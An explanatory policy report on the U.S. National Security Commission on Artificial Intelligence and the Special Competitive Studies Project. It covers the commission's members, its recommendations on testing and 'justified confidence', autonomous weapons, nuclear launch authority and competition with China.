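# The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Special Competitive Studies Project

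## The commission, its successor and the evidence about them

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised the United States government on artificial intelligence (AI). It worked from March 2019 until 1 October 2021, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Four days after it closed, Schmidt announced a private think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to continue and broaden its work. The commission's members and staff and SCSP's leaders and staff form a network with unusual influence over American AI policy, since Congress wrote some of the commission's recommendations into law. Their advice aimed to keep AI from doing harm and to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, especially China. How much weight did the network give to each aim?

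### The law and the members

The U.S. Congress created the commission in the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), the annual defence policy law, which took effect on 13 August 2018. In section 1051 Congress told the commission to consider how the United States could "advance the development" of AI to meet its security and defence needs, and listed ten topics for review. The list, which appears among the organisational papers that NSCAI (2020) later released, does not name testing or reliability. Five of the topics concern national advantage: competitiveness, keeping a technological lead, foreign investment and cooperation, research funding, and recruiting talent. One covers the risks of military AI, including the laws of war and the danger that a conflict escalates, and another covers ethics. The other three are data standards, the management of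 AI as it evolves, and anything else the commissioners thought relevant to defence.

When the commissioners gave more pages to competition than to accidents, they were partly doing what Congress had asked. SCSP had no such instructions, so its choice of subjects is better evidence of what the network cared about.

The commission had 15 members. The defence secretary chose two, the commerce secretary chose one, and the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose one apiece. Inside Defense, a trade news service, identified who chose each member.

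| Commissioner | Position at the time | Who made the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, chair | Technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company | Rep. Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
| Robert Work, vice chair | Center for a New American Security; former deputy defence secretary | Sen. Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
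| Steve Chien | Head of the AI group, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
| Mignon Clyburn | Former member, Federal Communications Commission | Rep. Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel, a venture fund with CIA backing | Sen. Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
| Kenneth Ford | Chief executive, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Sen. Bill Nelson (D), Senate Commerce |
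| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Director, Microsoft Research Labs | Rep. Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners; founder of In-Q-Tel | Department of Commerce |
| William Mark | Head of computing sciences, SRI International | Department of Defense |
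| Jason Matheny | Founding director, Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Sen. Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
| Katharina McFarland | Consultant; former Army acquisition chief | Sen. Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | Department of Defense |

Warner had first picked a sitting senator, Martin Heinrich, and turned to Darby after the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve. Republicans and Democrats each chose six commissioners, and President Trump's cabinet departments chose the other three. Six of the 15 worked for or advised Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon or Google, counting Louie, who sat on Google's technical advisory board. Matheny's background was unusual among the commissioners because he had studied existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before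 running the intelligence agencies' research arm.

### From the first meeting to the final report

The commissioners first met on 11 March 2019 in Arlington, Virginia. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group that sued the commission for its records, included the commission's early press releases and first report to Congress in a court filing, *Index of Exhibits* (2020). By July the commission had a staff of about 20, and the commissioners had formed four working groups on leadership in AI research, leadership in national security applications, the workforce, and international competitiveness and cooperation. Three side projects covered responsible and ethical use, data, and public-private partnerships.

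On 4 November 2019 the commission gave Congress an interim report with 27 preliminary judgements and seven principles. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) restated the principles, which come to this:

1. Global leadership in AI is a national security priority.
2. Adopting AI for defence and security is urgent.
3. Company leaders and officials share responsibility for Americans' welfare and security.
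4. People still matter most, and talent drives progress in AI.
5. Free inquiry must survive.
6. Ethics and strategic necessity are compatible.
7. American AI must reflect American values, including the rule of law.

Leadership and speed come first among the principles. The sixth principle comes closest to addressing the balance between safety and competition. Read strictly, it claims only that the two can go together, which is often true, but it gives no guidance for cases where they conflict, and those cases would show which takes priority. The interim report also set out five lines of effort, which Military & Aerospace Electronics summarised in *Research, applications, talent, training, and cooperation frame report on artificial intelligence (AI)* (2019): fund research, apply AI to security missions, train and recruit talent, protect American technology advantages, and organise cooperation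 abroad. Schmidt had few doubts about where the inquiry was heading. Sixteen months before the final report came out, he promised that it "will say how we will win this competition."

The commissioners began giving advice before then because AI was moving fast and Congress would settle the next year's budget in 2020 whether or not they had finished. They sent recommendations in March and July 2020 and a second interim report in October. The March recommendations covered research funding, faster adoption of AI in the Pentagon, hiring, computer chips, allies and ethics, with a classified annex on threats. In the July memo, the commissioners admitted that they were writing ethical guidelines while "many of the implications remain hypothetical, not yet real" (NSCAI, 2020).

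The commissioners approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers how the government should build, test and use AI for defence and intelligence. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers research, talent, chips and the contest with China. NSCAI's *The Final Report* has 16 chapters and a set of "Blueprints for Action", which give detailed steps for the government to take.

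Congress set the commission to end in October 2020, but it got another year and closed on 1 October 2021. Its members used the extra time to press for adoption of the report. On 5 October the Special Competitive Studies Project (2021) announced itself as an initiative to strengthen America's "long-term global competitiveness" in an age of AI and other new technologies. Its model was a Cold War study group that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. Schmidt headed the project, which received money from his family's philanthropy. Its board included Work and Thornberry, the congressman who had put Schmidt on the commission. Ylli Bajraktari, listed as the commission's executive director in NSCAI's *Staff List*, became the project's chief executive.

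### What an advisory commission can do

Besides investigating and recommending, a commission of this kind can make its recommendations easy to adopt. In the *Preface* to its final report, NSCAI described supplying draft executive orders and draft legislative text, so that a member of Congress who liked an idea had text ready for a bill. Congress took up several of the commission's recommendations in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, before the final report existed.

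The commission could not make rules for AI companies or the armed forces, give orders to an agency, or pay for the programmes it proposed. Congress gave it $10 million from the defence budget to run the commission itself. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued, the government's lawyers argued that the commission had no independent authority and was "purely advisory in nature", and EPIC agreed with that description. But in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the commission was a federal agency and had to answer requests for its records.

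A recommendation is good evidence of the commission's priorities even if it failed in Congress. Whether it became law also depended on legislators, who had their own reasons for supporting or opposing it.

### Two meanings of "safety"

People in this debate use the word "safety" for two different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

One is reliability, which means that a system does its job, in the conditions where people will use it, without failing in harmful ways. For example, software that picks out vehicles in drone footage should still work in snow, on a truck model missing from its training data, and when an enemy paints the truck to fool it. Engineers can write down what the system should do and check whether it does so. These checks are usually called TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). The commission's standard was "justified confidence", meaning evidence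 good enough for how much people will depend on the system.

The other is the prevention of severe harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model has no single job to test it against. The fear is that someone could use it to build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or that it could pursue aims its makers did not intend, which AI safety researchers call misalignment, and people could lose control of it. Reliability doesn't prevent these harms, because a model that gives accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus is more dangerous than one that makes mistakes.

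Better testing of military software is therefore solid evidence of concern for reliability but rather weak evidence of concern about severe harm. Congress did not separate the two in its 2018 definition of AI, which covered any system that learns from experience or performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight. Both the drone software and a frontier model fit that definition. The commissioners did have some contact with people who worry about catastrophe, including Matheny, who was himself a commissioner. In October 2020, three groups that work on catastrophic risk or on keeping AI under human control submitted a joint comment on the commission's work (GCRI, FLI and CHAI, 2020). They asked, among other things, that the final report address pandemics and other "non-traditional" security concerns.

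### Generative AI and the change of subject in 2022

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in training data. A text model learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of writing, and is then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot of this type, on 30 November 2022, 20 months after the commission's final report and about a year after SCSP opened.

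The method was not new in 2022, but now legislators, their staff and their constituents could type in a question and get a fluent answer. That made AI a matter of ordinary politics, which reports on defence software had never done. The policy tools changed too. Much of the commission's advice on testing assumed a government buyer, who can refuse a system that fails. ChatGPT went straight from a private company to the public, and it was a general tool, so nobody could list in advance the tasks to test it on. Within months the debate had moved to whether government should regulate, or even slow down, the companies that build frontier models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the FLI of the 2020 comment, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The commission had closed before any of this, so SCSP had to take a position instead.

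### The evidence, and a rule for sorting it

The commission's official text is the best record of what its 15 members agreed to, but it is a poor guide to how strongly they felt, because they reached it by consensus and could praise a subject without committing to anything. Funding requests and draft laws are better evidence of their priorities. NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* includes both, so readers can compare how much the commission praised a subject with how much money it requested. A small request does not always mean a low priority, since writing a testing standard costs far less than building a chip factory.

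Staffing and court records show who did the work, who paid them and what they tried to keep private. Many of these records are public only because EPIC sued. In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia went further than its earlier ruling and held, in *EPIC v. Nat'l Sec. Comm'n on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that the law on open advisory committees also applied to the commission. A person's employer or donor can suggest an interest, but does not prove that the interest changed a recommendation. SCSP is a private body that neither disclosure law covers, so researchers must rely more on its published reports, which present finished arguments without the internal disagreements. The last source is testimony, such as that of four commissioners before a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives. Witnesses under questioning sometimes have to rank their aims, which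 report writers can avoid, but they also fit their answers to the people asking.

To compare safety and competitiveness across all this material, this report classifies every recommendation by its stated aim. A recommendation is a safety measure if its stated aim is to prevent harm from AI failure, misuse or loss of control. It is a competitiveness measure if its stated aim is faster AI development or adoption, or a lead over a rival state. A recommendation with both stated aims counts as both.

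The clearest competitiveness measure is the commission's call to stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It appears in the commission's announcement of its final report, which Datanami carried as *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). An example of a safety measure is the commission's March 2020 advice that agencies document their data, models and systems so that others can trace and audit them and hold someone accountable. The commission didn't justify this advice by speed or rivalry, and such records exist to catch failure and misuse, though reading "accountability" as prevention of harm goes slightly beyond the text.

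One recommendation in the same memo counts as both. It called for doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research to $2 billion for fiscal year 2021. The main aim was to keep America's lead in research, but the commissioners also expected the money to help develop technical and ethical standards for AI. A brief mention of standards should not make a research budget count as a safety programme, so it matters which aim the money mainly serves. Another weakness of the rule is that it relies on the reasons people give. Officials who want AI adopted quickly have an incentive to call a measure safe, just as those who want more testing have an incentive to call it a way of beating China.

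## What the 2021 report said about testing, reliability and autonomous weapons

Two chapters of the commission's final report deal with AI that fails or does harm. Chapter 7 covers how agencies should test AI and decide when to rely on it. Chapter 4 covers autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention. Nearly all of this material concerns reliability rather than severe harm from frontier models.

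### Justified confidence

Chapter 7 of the NSCAI report, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, begins with the rule that agencies must develop and field AI with justified confidence. The commissioners took the phrase "justified confidence" from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard on assurance. Engineers use "assurance" to mean having good grounds to believe a claim about a system, such as that a train's brakes will stop it within a certain distance. Under the standard, people need such grounds before they depend on a system, and they need stronger grounds the more they depend on it.

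The more people depend on a system, the more confident they need to be in it, because dependence removes the other safeguards. An analyst who lets software sort photographs and then looks at each one will catch many of its mistakes. If a missile battery fires on the software's output, nobody catches them. The software makes the same number of errors in both cases, but each one does far more harm in the second. Confidence in a system is therefore justified only for a particular use, and the evidence behind it may not cover the next one.

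The commissioners left officials to decide "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence." They gave no number, and no single number would have suited every mission. The January 2021 version, NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), illustrates the range. In combat, it may be reasonable to use a system that might fail if it offers an immediate advantage. In other cases, a commander might want "the highest assurances" before putting lives at risk. The same test can therefore justify holding a system back or fielding one known to be unreliable, and an official who thinks delay could lose a war will accept rather little confidence.

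### Five problems and what to do about them

The chapter starts with robustness and reliability. Software that recognises objects can produce false positives, reporting something that is not there, and false negatives, missing something that is. It is also often brittle, meaning it performs badly at the edge of the conditions it can handle, and that edge is hard to predict. People have limits too, but the commissioners noted that scientists understand less about why, when and how AI systems fail. The software can also be biased, and enemies can attack it.

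NSCAI wanted more federal research on security and robustness, and on making AI easier to interpret, so that users could see whether it was working as intended. Because some failures would still occur, the commissioners also wanted designs that limit the damage. Each AI component would check the data coming in and check its own results before passing them on. A monitor would watch for anomalies, though they warned that a monitor can give spies another way in. They also suggested labels stating the narrow task for which developers had built and tested a system, so that a user with a different task would know to test it again.

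A good test result can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a classifier that looks for missile launchers in satellite images detects 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the images that contain none. In a test on 1,000 images, half of them with launchers, it flags 475 images with launchers and 5 without, so about 99% of its alarms are right.

Now an intelligence agency runs the same classifier on 100,000 images of a large region, only 10 of which show a launcher. The classifier flags nine or ten of those, along with about 1,000 images without one, so about 99% of its alarms are now wrong. No enemy has tampered with the software. The only change is that the share of images with a launcher has fallen from one in two to one in 10,000.

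Let *p* be the share of images with a target, *s* the share of targets that the software finds, and *f* its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* can produce far more false alarms than true ones. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500. To be 95% sure of a rate that low, testers would need to run about 32,000 empty images without a false alarm. Those images would also have to resemble the ones the agency will encounter in use, which is the harder condition to meet.

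The classifier is very good as a filter, because it cuts an analyst's pile from 100,000 images to about 1,000 and misses only one launcher in 20. It would be disastrous as the trigger for an air strike. The same test results can justify one use and not the other because the two uses depend on the classifier to very different degrees.

On human-AI teaming, the commissioners observed that people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others. An analyst who remembers the 99% from the test may believe every alarm, while one who has worked through 300 false alarms may stop looking just before the real launcher appears. The commissioners also worried about overloading people with information, about handing control back and forth between person and machine, and about operators who lose track of events and cannot step in when they need to. They proposed long-running research in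 the national security laboratories, with continual testing by the people who would use the systems. They also said agencies should define the humans' roles, train them, and decide how well a machine must perform compared with a person.

The report's language on TEVV is stronger. The commissioners wrote that the methods for older systems were not sufficient and that the government would need "an entirely new type of TEVV". The problems already described explain why. Engineers who test a conventional radio know what its parts should do, and if it works at two temperatures, they can usually assume that it works in between. A machine-learning system gets its rules from data, so testers cannot read them and look for gaps. Good results on familiar images don't guarantee good results in snow or smoke. Testers don't know where the system's competence ends, so they can't be sure they have tested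 near that limit. An attacker will look for an input that fools the system, and a high average score is little evidence that no such input exists. Testing only the software also misses the mistakes people make when they use it.

NSCAI asked the Defense Department to test systems continuously rather than once. It also asked the department to make testing tools more widely available, build or update physical and simulated test ranges, and restructure the processes behind its requirements for design, development and testing. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to supply standards, metrics and tools and keep them up to date. The commission was asking for research as much as for rules. In a table in the January draft, the commissioners listed as an open challenge how to know what amount and type of testing is enough for a given use,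 the central question for justified confidence.

The fourth problem is leadership. The commissioners feared that leaders and users who didn't know a system's limits would misuse it. At the time, only the Defense Department had a dedicated lead for responsible AI. In other national security agencies, employees typically volunteered to do the job part-time. The commissioners wanted a full-time senior official in every such agency and in each armed service, with influence over training and purchasing. They also wanted a standing group of experts in the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal AI work, to advise agencies that asked.

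The last problem was accountability. The commissioners feared that officials would not find critical flaws "in time to prevent inadvertent disasters", or that nobody would answer for misuse. Agencies had trouble seeing what their own systems were doing, and vendors wanted clear rules on which auditing features to build in. The commissioners proposed extending existing accountability policies to cover a system's whole life, with audits, a way for individuals to raise concerns, a review mechanism for the most sensitive or high-risk systems, and appeals for people affected by a system's actions.

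The practical detail is in a companion framework, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), which sorts recommended practices into five categories: democratic values and the rule of law, engineering, system performance, human-AI interaction, and accountability. Eric Horvitz chaired the commission's work on ethics, with Matheny, Clyburn and Griffiths. The commission published an early version of the framework in July 2020 and included a later one as an appendix to the final report. For each category, the framework describes a current difficulty, lists practices, and identifies gaps for researchers to fill. One difficulty is that software that helps the armed forces evaluate their personnel can carry old biases into new decisions if its model weighs the factors behind past promotions.

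Horvitz and colleagues called their practices "a floor, rather than a ceiling". They used "aligning" mainly to mean bringing AI into line with the Constitution, statutes and treaties. They also touched on how engineers encode objectives and trade-offs in a running system. AI safety researchers study something close to this under the name of alignment, but in the framework it is part of making government systems respect American law and values.

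### Would anyone use an unsafe system?

Chapter 7 opens by arguing that nobody will back AI systems that keep failing or that could do serious harm by behaving unpredictably. Leaders and operators would reject them, Congress would refuse to pay for them, and the public would turn against them. This is a shrewd argument to make to people who want AI quickly, since it gives them the same goal as test engineers. It is also often true, because people stop using a system they chose when its failures are frequent and visible and hurt them.

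The argument weakens if any of those conditions is missing. If a warning system works for 999 days and mistakes a flock of birds for an attack on the next, its users will already rely on it by then. Civilians near a target can be harmed by a targeting error but have no say in whether the system is bought. Chapter 7's own point that people can trust machines too much complicates its opening, because those people will adopt systems they should refuse.

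An unsafe system can also be useful enough to keep. In Chapter 4, the commissioners wrote that Russia had sent poorly performing robotic ground vehicles into combat in Syria. They warned in the same passage that states might come under pressure to field untested systems quickly, because success in battle would increasingly depend on AI. On this account, governments adopt unreliable AI when they are most afraid of losing. The commissioners applied the warning chiefly to Russia and China, but the United States was also competing and so faced the same pressure.

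Misuse escapes the argument altogether, since there reliability is part of the danger.

If the reason for safety testing is that untested systems won't sell, that reason disappears once they do sell. In the introduction to the January draft, NSCAI wrote that delay would push "all of the risk" onto the next generation, but that hurrying would be "counterproductive and dangerous" if it made Americans lose confidence in what AI could offer. Adoption wasn't the commissioners' only concern, however. The chapter gives preventing disasters as a reason in its own right, and they wanted better testing to reduce "unanticipated outcomes". Most of the chapter's recommendations are safety measures by their stated aims, though its opening presents them all as ways to speed adoption too.

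### A paragraph on general AI

The commissioners said little about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The report's primer on the technology, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, lists "more general" AI last among five research frontiers, after human-AI teaming, new ways of learning, computing on small devices, and reasoning. In it, the commissioners wrote that AI so far had "narrow and deep competencies" fundamentally different from human ones.

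The commissioners gave general AI ability one paragraph of about 200 words in the January draft, which runs to more than 120 pages. They described a debate over whether it would come from particular breakthroughs or from steady progress across many skills, and they expected an "enormous impact" on the economy, society and security if it came. They also wrote that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and that the United States "should not shy away" from working towards them. The subject also has one row in a table in the draft's chapter on warfare. The paragraph contains no warning about losing control of such a system and no proposal for keeping control, so its recommendation is a competitiveness measure.

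The commissioners had little basis for the timing. In the same primer, they remarked that forecasting AI is difficult and that few people five years earlier would have predicted software that writes almost like a human. Having just seen experts surprised, they were badly placed to rule out another surprise for decades. Chapter 4 does use the words "loss of control", but only in discussing how to keep particular weapons from spreading or reaching unauthorised users.

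### The case against banning autonomous weapons

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a treaty on conventional arms. In its 2019 interim report the commission insisted on a human role in any lethal autonomous weapon even though there was no agreement on a ban, as Breaking Defense (2019) reported. By March 2021 the commissioners opposed a global ban, a position they took in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*.

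The commissioners judged that armed forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully if a human commander or operator authorises the use and engineers have designed and tested the weapon properly. They linked this judgement to principles of international humanitarian law, the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks that would harm civilians more than the expected military gain can justify, and the commissioners left that moral judgement to a human. They also held that a person must answer for how the weapon behaves.

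The commissioners accepted that once a human has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may complete the remaining steps without further approval. How many steps it takes alone should depend on how uncertain its behaviour is, how grave the threat is and how much time there is. A weapon that spends a long time over a changing city should check back with its operator more often than one under the sea. The commissioners thought that requiring approval for every step could drive commanders to use less precise, unguided weapons and so cause more destruction.

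The commissioners also concluded that the Pentagon's existing procedures "are capable of ensuring" that the United States fields safe and reliable weapon systems. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon when development begins and again before fielding, and a weapon must be tested again after a change to how it operates.

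That is hard to reconcile with Chapter 7, where the same commissioners wrote that existing testing could not provide the assurance agencies needed. They partly addressed the conflict by referring readers of Chapter 4 to Chapter 7 for the necessary changes. On a charitable reading, the two chapters also deal with different problems, since the directive specifies who must approve a weapon and when, while Chapter 7 concerns whether anyone knows how to test it. An approval process can be sound even if the tests it relies on are not, but in that case the procedures cannot ensure much until the new tests exist.

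NSCAI gave several reasons for opposing a ban. States had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, so a treaty might be vague or might cover weapons that America already used. Nobody could verify compliance, because autonomy depends largely on software and no country will let foreign inspectors read its weapons' code at short notice. Russia and China would probably make empty promises, leaving the pressure on countries that keep their word. If some allies joined and the United States did not, American and allied forces would find it harder to fight together.

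Supporters of a ban doubt the claim about lawful use. Some human rights and arms control advocates say that nobody can rely on a fully autonomous weapon to obey the laws of war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. According to a legal criticism in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, the commissioners treated unpredictability mainly as a cause of escalation between states and could have looked harder at what it means for civilians. Part of the worry is that the person who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, so it is difficult to see how that person can weigh the harm to anyone near the target.

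The commission answered that a human has authorised the attack and remains responsible. The dispute is therefore about whether approving a group of targets in advance amounts to a judgement about each strike. In a quiet stretch of ocean it plausibly does, since there is little else for the weapon to hit. For cities, the commissioners relied on more frequent check-ins, which concedes some of the critics' point. They wrote that the commander is "clearly accountable" when a properly designed and tested weapon correctly carries out the commander's intent. Their account of responsibility is weaker for the harder case, when the weapon doesn't do so. For that case, they mainly told states to design and test weapons well and to have rigorous procedures.

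As humanitarian evidence for autonomous weapons, the commissioners cited a study of the war in Afghanistan, which found that mistaken identity accounted for about half of the incidents in which American forces caused civilian casualties. Better recognition software might well prevent some of those deaths, but it could do so while advising a soldier who still makes the decision. The figure therefore supports using AI in targeting, but it is little evidence for letting a weapon select its own targets.

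The point about verification is stronger, because two drones can look identical and differ only in a software setting. Campaigners for an enforceable treaty have to explain how inspectors would tell such drones apart. The commissioners said they could support limits on specific technologies if states could verify compliance, and they asked the Defense and Energy departments to work on ways to do so. One idea was for weapons to keep tamper-proof records of their operation, which inspectors could spot-check when they suspected a violation.

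### Nuclear launch and talks with rivals

The commissioners put less weight on verification for nuclear weapons. They asked the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and to press Russia and China to declare the same. AI could still help with early warning and with filtering out false detections. Reports suggested that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorisation, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to make an equivalent commitment to human control.

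NSCAI admitted that nobody could verify such pledges, but argued that they could still be stabilising. It wrongly called the problem "a classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, so an unverifiable promise is worth nothing. The commissioners described countries that would have less reason to automate their launch systems if they believed that others were holding back. Game theorists call that an assurance game, or a stag hunt. A promise can help in such a game even without inspectors, because each side would rather keep it as long as it expects the other to.

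The commissioners thought Russian and Chinese promises would be useful on nuclear launch but "empty" on autonomous weapons. One possible reason is that handing a nuclear launch to software endangers the country that does it, whereas a country that secretly kept autonomous drones might gain an advantage. Another is that a nuclear pledge would confirm what the United States already did, while a weapons ban would take away something it wanted. The commissioners were open about this second reason and listed "U.S. strategic interests" among their grounds.

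Their other proposals dealt with unintended wars. Systems may fail or interact in untested ways, and AI may speed up fighting until leaders have no time to de-escalate. The commissioners wanted the existing US security dialogue with Russia to cover AI. China had resisted a similar dialogue for nearly a decade, but had recently shown interest in formal talks about military AI. In time the three countries might agree on rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They might also build in "automated escalation tripwires" to stop a conflict from escalating without human intervention.

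The commissioners were willing to share some safety technology with these rivals. They cited as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon, which the United States shared with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. They were unsure whether AI had an equivalent that would not also make the other side's weapons much better. The stated aim of these measures is safety, and they depend on cooperation with countries that the rest of the report treats as competitors. The commissioners' proposals for allies combined safety with competition. They recommended that the United States develop shared standards with allies for testing autonomous weapons, and use the same meetings to warn them against a ban.

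### The testing problem since 2021

Later experts largely agreed with the commission about testing. *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) records a September 2022 workshop that took its theme from the commission's phrase "justified confidence". The workshop was organised by the Army's research board at the National Academies, which advise the government on science. A National Academies committee studying the Air Force went further in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), endorsing the call for continuous testing, including monitoring of systems in use. Although the Air Force had decades of experience with aircraft and missiles, the committee found that existing test procedures did not translate directly to AI, which is opaque, depends on data, gives probabilistic answers and may keep learning.

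The commission had wanted NIST to supply metrics and tools that agencies could use, but in a July 2025 outline for a proposed international standard on TEVV, NIST planned only an overarching framework. It considered specific prescriptions premature because AI and the methods for testing it were changing so quickly. NIST has since sought comments on a four-stage method for designing tests, described in UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework*. The method covers language models and AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and organisations would use it to build an assessment around their own risks. This fits the idea that confidence in a system should be tied to a particular use, but it leaves each organisation to decide how much confidence is enough.

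*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls brittleness, opacity and weakness to attack "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It proposes requiring developers to obtain certification before the military awards a contract, with a standard document listing the assessments they performed, representative training data, known ways of failing and appropriate uses. In 2021 the commissioners had only suggested that experts "explore the possibility" of such labels. The group also argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system reaches the field. If that is right, Chapter 4 relies too heavily on the commander who authorises an attack, because that person cannot repair the design.

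### Reading priorities from the wording

Between January and March 2021 the commissioners changed some of their wording.

| Subject | January draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty banning autonomous weapons | "not in the interest" of American or international security | "not currently in the interest" |
| AI target recognition | "can reduce" mistaken identity | has the "potential to reduce" it |
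| China's weapons | China has developed autonomous weapons and is spreading them | China is pursuing more autonomy and exports armed drones with autonomous functions |
| Pentagon testing | Adopt a "sweeping package" of methods and resources | "Tailor and develop" policies and capabilities |
| System failure | Limit the "worst-case consequences" | Limit the "consequences" |

The changes to Chapter 4 make its claims more careful, and the word "currently" leaves room for a different position on a ban later. In Chapter 7 the commissioners dropped two forceful phrases about testing and failure, but they also added a demand to restructure the processes behind requirements for design and testing. That demand may matter more than the word "sweeping". The text doesn't show who asked for the changes or why.

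FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* gave a simpler summary of the full report, which runs to more than 700 pages, saying that the government needed to field AI quickly. That is fair to the report's emphasis, but emphasis is weaker evidence of the commission's priorities than a choice. Counting pages or action plans can also mislead. Chapter 4 has no separate "Blueprint for Action" because, the commissioners explained, the subject was so important that they put the detailed steps in the chapter itself.

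The 2021 report recommended that the United States keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands and say so publicly. If Russia and China refused to do the same, the commissioners advised organising international pressure against them, and did not suggest that America should then automate its own launch decisions. On this question they put safety ahead of matching a rival, and the recommendation is better evidence of their priorities because it did not depend on what rivals did. However, the policy was already in place and required nothing new of the country.

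## What the 2021 report said about competition with China

Part II takes up eight of the final report's 16 chapters. It covers competition over technology, mainly with China, and most of its recommendations are measures to improve competitiveness.

### The case for a national strategy

The commissioners held that AI is a source of national power because it improves so many other things. A country that uses it well in factories, hospitals and laboratories becomes richer and can then afford strong armed forces and influence abroad. In NSCAI's *Chapter 9*, they wrote that the nation with the "most resilient and productive economic base" would be best placed to lead the world. They also expected early leads to grow. A platform with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms, and the better service attracts more users until only a few companies are left. In the January 2021 draft,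 NSCAI argued that if those companies were Chinese, China could harvest foreigners' data and put pressure on countries that relied on its networks.

The commissioners thought China was capable of leading the world in AI, and its government had published a plan in 2017 to do so by 2030. The government supported "national champion" companies such as Huawei and Baidu, and it tried to turn commercial advances into military power under a policy called military-civil fusion. The commissioners wrote that China's laboratories, investors and scientific papers worried them only because the country's rulers were authoritarian and a threat to American interests.

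Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Security agencies had too few people who could buy, build or use AI. Officials praised AI in speeches but spent little on it, nobody in the White House was in charge of technology strategy, and factories abroad made the most advanced chips. The commissioners did not expect even the largest American companies to match the resources of the Chinese state. They concluded that the federal government must "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it".

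That conclusion follows only if America's rank matters as well as its level. American doctors with a good diagnostic tool are no worse off because Chinese doctors have one too. For weapons, and for platforms that lock in their users, being second can be a serious disadvantage. Schmidt and Work partly made this distinction. They wanted to "race together with partners" on things like vaccines, but insisted that America had to win the part of the competition that was sharpening its rivalry with China. The report's slogans about winning the AI era leave out this distinction.

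### How good was the evidence?

The evidence for China's ambitions was strong because it came from the Chinese government's own published plans, which included dates. The evidence of China's scale was also good. According to the January draft, the number of science and engineering graduates from Chinese universities grew by 360% between 2000 and 2014, compared with 54% in the United States. In 2019 Chinese researchers submitted more papers to one of the oldest AI conferences than researchers from any other country, and had more accepted.

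The commissioners gave much less evidence for China's rank. They conceded that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, but said that the gap was closing quickly and that China stood "a reasonable chance" of overtaking within a decade. Schmidt and Work made a stronger claim in their letter, calling China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". In the January draft, the footnote to that claim cites only an August 2020 essay by Schmidt, the commission's own chairman, and the political scientist Graham Allison. The sources for the forecast about overtaking are the same essay, a CNBC story, and a magazine article headlined with the prediction that China might soon have the best AI research. This sourcing does not make either claim false.

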